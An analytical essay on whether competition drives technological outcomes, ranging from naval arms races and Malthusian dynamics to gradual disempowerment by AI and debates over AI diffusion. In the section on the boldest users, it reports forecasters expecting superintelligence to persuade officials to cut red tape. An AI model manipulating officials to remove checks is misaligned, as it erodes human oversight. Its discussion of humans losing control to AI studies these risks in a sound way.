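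Much of this fits the realist account. A new machine reset the competition, each side misread the other, and after great expense they ranked as they had at the start. It is harder to explain on realist grounds why Germany entered the race at all. With France on one border and Russia on the other, a government thinking only of safety would have put its army first, as some German critics urged at the time. Shipbuilders, newspapers and popular navy leagues pressed for ships instead, and many Germans wanted a great fleet because great nations had one, so honour explains the decision better than anarchy does. Some historians of the Royal Navy also doubt that Germany was as central to British policy as is usually thought, since Britain had an empire to defend in every ocean.

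### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, three of the victors began another naval arms race. The United States had announced plans for a fleet of 50 modern battleships, Japan authorised eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain designed bigger ships of its own. All three were reluctant to pay for these ships. At a conference in Washington that opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building at once and scrap many of the ships they had.

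In February 1922, five powers signed a treaty limiting the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers (*Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database).

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital-ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
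| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which left Japan the strongest power in its own waters.

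Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage but got 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because limits would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, and because Japan was likely to lose an unlimited race. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew the lowest figure Tokyo would accept. This spying removed some of the uncertainty that drives the security dilemma. Japan's share was close to the 58% that Germany had reached relative to Britain by building ships.

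Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three largest navies gave up 70 existing or planned capital ships: 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese. 1914-1918-online calls it the first naval disarmament treaty to limit capital ships in practice. Battleship building did not resume in earnest until the mid-1930s. But the delegates could not agree on limits to the total number of cruisers or submarines. They capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each, and the navies promptly competed to build ships of exactly that size. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, set some of the missing limits.

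Japan announced in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired two years later. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start as a mark of inferiority, and their faction gained influence as Japan expanded in China. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, argued for staying in. He had seen the car factories of Detroit and the oilfields of Texas, and thought the treaty restrained the United States more than Japan. Other signatories had also weakened the agreement. Italy understated the size of its ships, and France exceeded its limit on new battleships after Britain made a separate naval agreement with Germany in 1935.

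For more than a decade, rivals with no common government left their most prestigious weapon largely unbuilt. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that anarchy makes arms races unavoidable, though realists can fairly point out that nobody could make Japan stay in the naval treaties. Restraint was easier because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so a cheat would have gained little before the others responded. Britain also gave up its long-standing naval supremacy to a rising power without a fight. Gilpin's theory can accommodate this only by treating the First World War as the contest that had already settled the matter.

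### Trade, democracy and norms

Liberal critics say that realists overlook what has changed inside and between states. One of their arguments rests on trade. A few years before 1914, the writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. Realists reply that Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war. That is strong evidence against the claim that trade makes war impossible, but it does not show that trade has no effect on the risk of war.

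The argument from democracy has better evidence. The political scientist Michael Doyle observed in the 1980s that established liberal democracies had almost never fought one another. Realists answer that there were few democracies before 1945, and that afterwards most of them relied on American protection against the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, France and Germany did not begin arming against each other. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that Europe would become more warlike once the superpowers withdrew, but American forces stayed, so his prediction remains untested.

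Constructivists object that anarchy does not by itself make states rivals, because shared ideas shape what states want and fear. Alexander Wendt argued that anarchy has no fixed consequences, and observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. A theory based only on the number of weapons would predict the reverse. Realists can explain the difference by adding geography and alliances, but they then rely on states' intentions, which their theory assumes cannot be known.

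The norm against conquest is harder to judge. Since 1945 states have very rarely annexed an entire recognised neighbour, which they once did often. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within months. Realists attribute this to American power and an interest in oil, and think the norm alone would have achieved nothing. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that a major power will still fight for territory. But many governments refused to recognise Russia's annexations and armed Ukraine, so Russia was penalised for conquest in a way that states seldom were in the eighteenth century.

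### What would count against the claim

If realists explain every arms race by fear and every arms treaty by prudence, no event can count against their theory. Gilpin admitted that his own realist theory could not predict when a great war would come, who would start it or what would follow. He compared it to the theory of evolution, which he thought could explain what had happened without making testable predictions.

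Waltz's distinction creates a similar problem. If only a government above states counts as real change, continuity is almost guaranteed and is little help in predicting whether the next technology will lead to war, a treaty or neither. In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a review of Waltz's main book, Ruggie took up Émile Durkheim's idea that a society develops according to how its members combine. The way members combined mattered in medieval Europe, which also had no effective common government. Kings, bishops, cities and the Pope held overlapping claims to the same land and people, so rivalry did not take the form of territorial states racing one another. Buzan (2014) assessed Gilpin's book as historical sociology and judged it, as his title says, *Brilliant but now wrong*.

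A narrower version of the claim, which evidence could refute, is that when a technology offers a decisive military advantage, rivals who can afford it and have no outside protector will race for it. Several cases of such rivals holding back for decades, without exhaustion or defeat, would count heavily against it. Argentina and Brazil are close to being such a case. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both. Realists can reply that neither country seriously threatened the other and that both were short of money, so this case alone does not settle the question.

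In *Understanding Global Conflict and Cooperation*, Nye and Welch (2014) find that some basic logics of cooperation, as well as conflict, have stayed surprisingly constant over the millennia. The same state system produced the dreadnought race and, within a generation, the Washington Naval Treaty. History therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that rivalry returns with each major military technology than to the claim that it always ends the same way.

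### The contest over AI

Realists can cite the United States and China as a current example. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", and three days later China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. To a realist, both are moves in the same rivalry, since a leader wants to stay ahead and a challenger gains from rules that bind the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang used this reasoning to predict that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to giving that rival dominance.

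Critics answer that talk of a race can produce one, as the rumours of 1909 helped to do. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, take a middle position in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that people need enough stability among competing powers before they can build a world in which humans live alongside advanced AI and keep meaningful control. They take the rivalry as given but think governments can influence its intensity. The naval precedent is only partly encouraging, because inspectors could count battleships from a harbour wall, whereas a government can copy or improve an AI model without any outward sign.

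## The view that old competitive pressures can lead somewhere new

The dreadnought race left Britain and Germany ranked roughly as they had started. Some writers think competition can also change how whole societies live, in ways their members never chose. Groups have always competed for land, wealth and safety, but the outcome can still be new because a technology may change which way of life wins.

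In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have picked. The definition leaves open whether the result is bad. It excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

### More food and more people

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus described the underlying mechanism in 1798. Suppose a valley grows just enough food to keep 1,000 people alive, and a better crop raises the harvest by 50%. At first everyone eats 50% more. Well-fed parents lose fewer children, so the population grows. At 0.5% a year, it reaches 1,500 in about 81 years, and each person is back to eating as much as before the better crop.

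The mechanism works only where land is limited and births exceed deaths whenever people eat well. It can also be slow. After the Black Death killed a third or more of the English in the fourteenth century, labourers' wages stayed high for over a century. Industrial economies escaped it because output grew faster than population, and later because people had fewer children.

Farming is the model case of a change that spread this way. A field yields more food than the same area of wild land, so farmers could live more densely than foragers. According to Assadi, farmers also tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. A band that preferred foraging could not safely keep to it unless its neighbours did too, and no Stone Age people could negotiate such an agreement across a whole continent. Going back was also hard,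 because foraging could not feed the larger population.

Skeletons suggest that early farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, researchers found that maize farmers had nearly 50% more tooth enamel defects, a sign of malnutrition, and four times as much of the bone damage associated with anaemia. The scientist Jared Diamond, who publicised these findings, called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that farming was not really a mistake, since nobody decided to adopt it.

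Skeletons are hard to interpret, however. The anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that lesions take time to form, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. Claims about foragers' happiness have even weaker support. *Was life better in hunter gatherer times*, on the blog Cold Takes, finds very little cited support for the claim that they had exceptional mental health.

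Competition also explains how farming spread better than it explains how farming began. DNA from ancient skeletons indicates that migrants from Anatolia carried farming into much of Europe, which fits Assadi's account. But the first farmers in Anatolia descended largely from local foragers, who presumably started planting for their own reasons.

### Which technologies a society can refuse

Opponents of technological determinism often say that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, accepts the image but told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. Many groups may ignore a new technique at first, but if one adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others eventually have to copy it or risk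 losing their resources to that group. Rivalry therefore limits which technologies a society can refuse if it wants to stay independent.

The same reasoning applies to forms of government. Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other ways of organising politics, partly because they rationalised their economies and could wage war more effectively.

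Sociologists of technology have objected that they don't find this force when they study cases closely. They find people with competing ideas of what a bicycle should be, and many designs that were abandoned. Dafoe replies that both accounts can be right at different scales, because individual choices matter a great deal in one workshop over ten years but much less across many rival societies over several centuries.

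Japan is the best-known test. Guns arrived there in 1543, and rival warlords were soon using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking, and in a popular version of the story Japan gave up the gun. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam warships, and the United States forced Japan to open its ports. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen and the new Meiji government was hurrying to catch up. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* presents this as a dramatic case of competitive pressure. The samurai lost their place in society. Carvalho (2025) observes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the world's most skilled swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

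Historians doubt much of this story. David Howell has described guns as common in the Tokugawa countryside, where villagers used them against boar and deer. The shoguns controlled firearms and kept the peace, and lords with no wars to fight had little reason to improve their weapons. Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, describes as mythology the familiar tale of an isolated, despotic country that modernised after Perry opened it. Stephen Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, used Japan as a natural experiment because guns were already developed when they arrived there at a known date, whereas in Europe they evolved over centuries. Morillo concluded that stronger government, more than guns, drove the military revolutions in both places.

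Dafoe's claim still holds after these corrections, but in a narrower form. Japan could let its weapons fall behind as long as it had peace at home and no stronger power arrived by sea. But Morillo's finding is a reason not to treat every change in how states are organised as the effect of a weapon. In *No True Scotland*, Maas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, and takes them as evidence that more paths were viable than people tend to assume.

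### A brief escape from subsistence

Modern countries do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi notes that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. In "This is the Dream Time" (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that this happens because wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries, giving people a surplus to spend on ideals and habits that do not help them compete. He expects this period to be short and to end in a return to poverty.

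Arithmetic supports the idea that growth must end. If income per person grew by 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would increase by a factor of about 10<sup>86</sup>, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Once growth stops, even a slowly rising population would eventually bring people back to subsistence. Assadi adds that rapid change currently protects uncompetitive institutions, because conditions shift before better-adapted rivals can displace them. If technology slowed down, those rivals would have time to do so.

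This view is weakest on population, because people in most rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves, the reverse of what Malthus expected. Hanson's answer again relies on selection. *Staying Like Foragers* predicts that less forager-like cultures, such as those that descendants of today's Amish and Haredim might build, will probably replace the present civilisation. That would require these groups to keep having large families and to keep most of their children loyal for many generations.

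Digital minds could bring Malthusian growth back much sooner, because they could copy themselves cheaply. Assadi suggests that competition would favour the copies that worked hardest and eliminate traits that did not help them compete, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the lost traits include consciousness.

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could allow people to choose their future:

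- A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but that almost nobody wants. States might form one by agreement, or a country with a large economic lead might impose it by conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%.
- Strong coordination could do the same without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving one spot along each day. They policed the system themselves.
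- A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its rivals. Some islanders in the Indian Ocean kept foraging because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

New technology might make agreements easier to check, but it could also help cheaters. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked innocent but secretly passed fakes. The winning program accepted objects containing very little nuclear material, so a state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

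If competition decides the future whenever all three conditions are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each factor at one half gets a chance of at least one in eight. Getting the bound below 1% with three equal factors would take about 78% confidence at every step that the condition will hold. These figures also assume that humanity survives and, more doubtfully, that competition always determines the outcome when the three conditions are absent. No world government exists today, and rivals can still threaten most countries, yet Assadi grants that constitutions and religions have shaped history for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

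### When states and markets need people less

Farming changed how people lived, but rulers still needed farmers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this kind of dependence, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do or an AI system that seeks power.

People influence states and markets deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because states and markets depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments need taxes from productive workers, soldiers who will fight and officials who will carry out orders. These needs give even selfish rulers a reason to build schools and extend rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated citizens helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies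 into democracies within two generations.

If AI became cheaper and better than people at most work, firms that kept human staff would lose business to those that did not. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, so consumers would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to serve them. Governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits. If machines also did the work of police and soldiers, an official could no longer stop an unpopular order by refusing to carry it out. Each decision would make sense to the person making it, and a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), whose work on states the paper cites, concluded that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

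Checks between institutions may not help. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, which would restore people's spending power but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but have little say, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more careful definition, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to recover it. Relying on AI is not enough by itself.

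The obvious reply is that earlier machines made human work more valuable, because they took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, points out that horses also became more valuable for a time. Railways replaced them over long distances, but the economy grew so much that demand for short-haul horses more than made up the loss. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at over 25 million around 1920. Then tractors and lorries, helped by better roads, took over nearly everything a horse could do, and by 1970 only about 3 million were left. A long run of gains from technology can therefore end. Whether it will end for human labour depends on whether some valuable work remains that AI cannot do better or more cheaply.

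### Oil states as a model

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use these rentier states, most of which sell oil, to predict what AI might do. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, because spending on schools does not increase oil revenue. In their view, AI would weaken it further, because it could also replace the people who run an oil state's army and offices, and it would not run out as oil does.

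But oil states vary enormously. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

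Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers perceived. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in the south early in his reign and used welfare to win people over. This fits the second of Drago and Laine's reasons. It weakens their argument about AI, because oil money alone did not lead the sultan to neglect Omanis. But it also strengthens the argument, because if fear of revolt produced the clinics, a ruler with automated police would have less reason to build them.

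Norway is a more hopeful exception. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies, as long as voters keep their power while the revenue changes. Researchers dispute the curse itself. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make governments more authoritarian.

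Some accounts also overstate it. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's health record alone makes that hard to believe.

### Votes, property, law and loyal assistants

Unlike horses, people can vote, and pensioners in many democracies have used their votes to secure generous benefits despite doing little paid work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but lose much of their influence, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the law is. The pensioners' success shows that a group can keep its political influence for decades after its members stop earning, but it does not show how voters would fare if nobody's work was needed, because pensioners live in countries that still need workers and soldiers.

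People can also own shares in the companies that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owners can lose influence when growth is rapid, but many aristocrats remained rich for generations, so it is poor evidence that owners become destitute. The greater problem is that most people own very little capital. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would share it out, because past large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

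Law could restrict what AI systems own or decide. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI weakens the state that is supposed to enforce such limits, because AI's power does not come from law and governments are building AI into their own basic functions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is less pessimistic about legal tools. It proposes the A-corp, a type of company through which the law could identify AI agents and hold them liable. Critics might say that A-corps would speed up disempowerment. The paper answers that the profits from automation will go somewhere with or without A-corps, and that other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies.

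Another hope is that everyone will have an AI assistant that faithfully looks after their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing such AI delegates, but they also warn that every system could obey its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. An employer's assistant would be just as loyal to the employer, and probably better funded. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a more immediate problem. It examines real conversations with AI assistants to see whether users come away with a distorted view of reality, adopt values that are not their own, or act against their values. Because it examines one conversation at a time, it can test whether an assistant serves its user but cannot measure the user's influence over a government or an economy.

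Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that they show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict, perhaps well before AI reaches the feared level, because people react to what they think is coming. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is the default outcome. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect surveillance and competition between countries to defeat it.

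The Industrial Revolution partly supports Jedlička. According to Carvalho, it caused so much upheaval that every advanced economy built a welfare state to prevent socialist revolution. But workers then had leverage because factories stopped when they walked out. Opponents of automation will have similar leverage only while employers and governments still need them, so *Position* argues for introducing AI taxes before that need disappears.

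## The view that institutions adapt, as they did before

The welfare states that followed the Industrial Revolution took generations to build, and governments had that much time because industry spread slowly. Writers who expect institutions to adapt to AI rely heavily on this slowness, arguing that a technology changes society only as fast as people reorganise their work around it, which leaves firms, professions and lawmakers time to adjust. The example they use most is the electric motor.

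### Forty years to electrify the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in 1990 with "The Dynamo and the Computer", which compared computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. David wrote that 1900 was about as long after Edison's light bulb and first power stations as 1990 was after Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) cites David's figures that, at the turn of the century, 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1919, and electric lighting did not reach half of homes until the 1920s.

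| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

For about three decades, US manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that this rate rose to more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few lucky inventions cannot explain the increase.

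In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts connected the machines to the shafts, so owners had to set the machines in parallel rows, whatever the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how owners moved away from this arrangement:

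1. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could stop while the others ran.
3. They gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and took the shafts down.

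Driving machines in groups typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a good result cut total costs by less than 1%. Unit drive brought much larger savings because owners could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them and run cranes where the shafts had been. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, since the roof no longer carried heavy machinery. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

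Informed engineers therefore knew about the gains two decades before most manufacturers obtained them. David attributed the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked well enough that scrapping them would have lost money. Architects and electrical engineers also had to adapt the new layout to many kinds of plant. Unit drive needed more motor capacity too, often five to seven times that of one motor driving the whole group, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

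Some of the causes lay outside the factory. David and Wright point out that electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, once regional utilities under state regulation were largely free of town governments' control and could raise capital for large connected networks. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped make industrial labour 50 to 70% more expensive, relative to other prices, than it had been a decade earlier. Ford openly shared its assembly-line methods. So changes in regulation and labour markets helped factories benefit from the dynamo.

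Simple arithmetic also explains part of the lag. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 30% and spreads along the usual S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. When 5% of producers have switched, the boost to productivity growth is about a sixth of its peak, which comes when about 54% have switched. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites the general result that the largest effect comes only after the halfway mark.

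American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which made David look prescient. But he warned against using the dynamo's history to predict when computers would raise productivity. The share of factory power that came from motors driving individual machines and shafts grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services that businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. David thought such a close match was probably a coincidence, and that what happened next depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

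The history of the dynamo is strong evidence that a major technology can take decades to produce large benefits, but much weaker evidence about safety. Those benefits came only after about half of industry had reorganised, whereas the first few users of a dangerous technology can do great harm.

### Diffusion and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the spread of general-purpose technologies matters more to a country's rise than being the first to dominate a few new industries, the explanation favoured by influential historians such as Paul Kennedy. General-purpose technologies are those, such as steam power or electricity, that people use across most of the economy and that change how they organise work. In Britain, according to Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity*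 (2024), cotton production surged after inventors mechanised spinning, but textiles account for only a small part of the later rise in productivity and income. Most of that rise came as machinery and the factory system spread through other industries over several decades.

Japan is the most useful test. In the 1980s its companies led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many American officials expected it to become the leading economic power. Instead, Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s. Ding's explanation is that American businesses adopted computers faster and more widely. Ding therefore advises governments to train many people to apply AI, and thinks the United States is better placed than China to do so.

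Critics find Ding's theory more helpful for understanding the past than the future. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that few politicians will invest in a reward that arrives decades later. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that governments can block a technology's spread, and ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. Ding's claims are fairly modest. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that the book examines how new technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology was the driving force, and does not fully explain why Britain became a great power.

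The theory is also about economic leadership, and a new weapon can change the military balance before the wider economy reorganises. Britain changed the naval balance this way with one new type of battleship. If AI's main military value lies in a few systems that a government can run itself, slow adoption by ordinary businesses will do little to reassure a rival.

### Speed limits on AI

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the lesson of electrification to AI. They expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades, because progress has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit.

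| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires slow experiments on people |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Mistakes in the real world are costly, so developers have to expand their tests gradually |
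| Adoption | A person or organisation decides to use a product | Safety concerns and regulation, as with medical devices |
| Diffusion | Use spreads and people reorganise their work | Workers need new skills, and organisations need new procedures |

Self-driving cars illustrate the second limit. The program AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more of them on the road at each stage.

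As evidence for the limit on adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Such caution seems sensible. A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

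Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it. On this view, faster progress in the laboratory does not by itself increase the danger, and existing regulators of medicine or transport can act where the harm would occur. They want governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering better evidence, and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from failures. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence because they expect such measures to make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

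The argument depends on outsiders being able to see deployment. A company that uses an unreleased model in its own research has deployed it without any hospital, court or regulator taking part in the decision.

### A call for serious reform

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were writing that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". This does not flatly contradict the earlier essay, because control and adaptation are different matters, and that essay had already called electricity and the internet "transformative". But the emphasis has clearly changed, and Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to study what the institutional change should be.

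Some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Opponents reply that new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle but think the opponents should go further, because regulators could ask whether computer simulations might make testing faster. They also criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. These proposals belong on the middle rungs of the ladder of institutional responses, where existing bodies reform their rules and governments sometimes add new bodies.

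Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has advanced rapidly on those. In the group's first tests, AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve. The difference between easily checked tasks and open-ended research helps to explain how AI can prove important theorems, which a computer can check, and still struggle to decide which research is worth doing.

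The revised view is more persuasive than the original because it gives more attention to institutional reform. It is also less reassuring because, if institutions need dramatic change, past adaptation can show only that such change is possible, not that it will happen in time.

### AI beside markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue for continuity on different grounds in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They hold that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and has been far messier than anyone could have foreseen. They see AI as another stage in what they call the "Long Industrial Revolution".

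Farrell and Shalizi use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as older examples. A language model creates a relationship between its users and the people who wrote the text it learned from, even though users seem to be dealing only with a machine. Researchers with access to the model and the text can trace some answers back to particular authors. Farrell and Shalizi consider it a category error to see such a model as a self-motivated agent in the making.

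They don't promise a good outcome, and they think nobody can predict what AI will do to society, although researchers can study the effects as they occur. They describe modern social science as a product of the enormous shocks of industrialisation. The comparison with bureaucracies is useful in practice because a government office can also cause harm that none of its staff intended, and societies have long experience of restraining offices through courts, audits and elections.

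The comparison is weaker for AI agents that work unsupervised, because they replace officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues fear losing that restraint.

### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the boldest would determine the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis program has to hold meetings, pay for the software, connect it to its records and train its staff. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT and asks for warning signs does none of this. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. Many people use it against their employer's policy. The forecasters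 argue that AI spreads so easily because it is general and somewhat humanlike, so a lawyer can consult it much like a paralegal.

The forecasters care most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so little prevents them from using each new model to help develop the next. The forecasters expect that once laboratories have superintelligence, it will help with obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

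They also doubt that the speed limits are fixed. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the long development of self-driving cars reflects how much data AI has needed, and future systems may need less. This is a good argument about driving, but it is less convincing about drug trials, where a system that learns faster still has to wait for patients to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of the argument about adoption. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% in three years. But most people used AI rarely. It accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends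 only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

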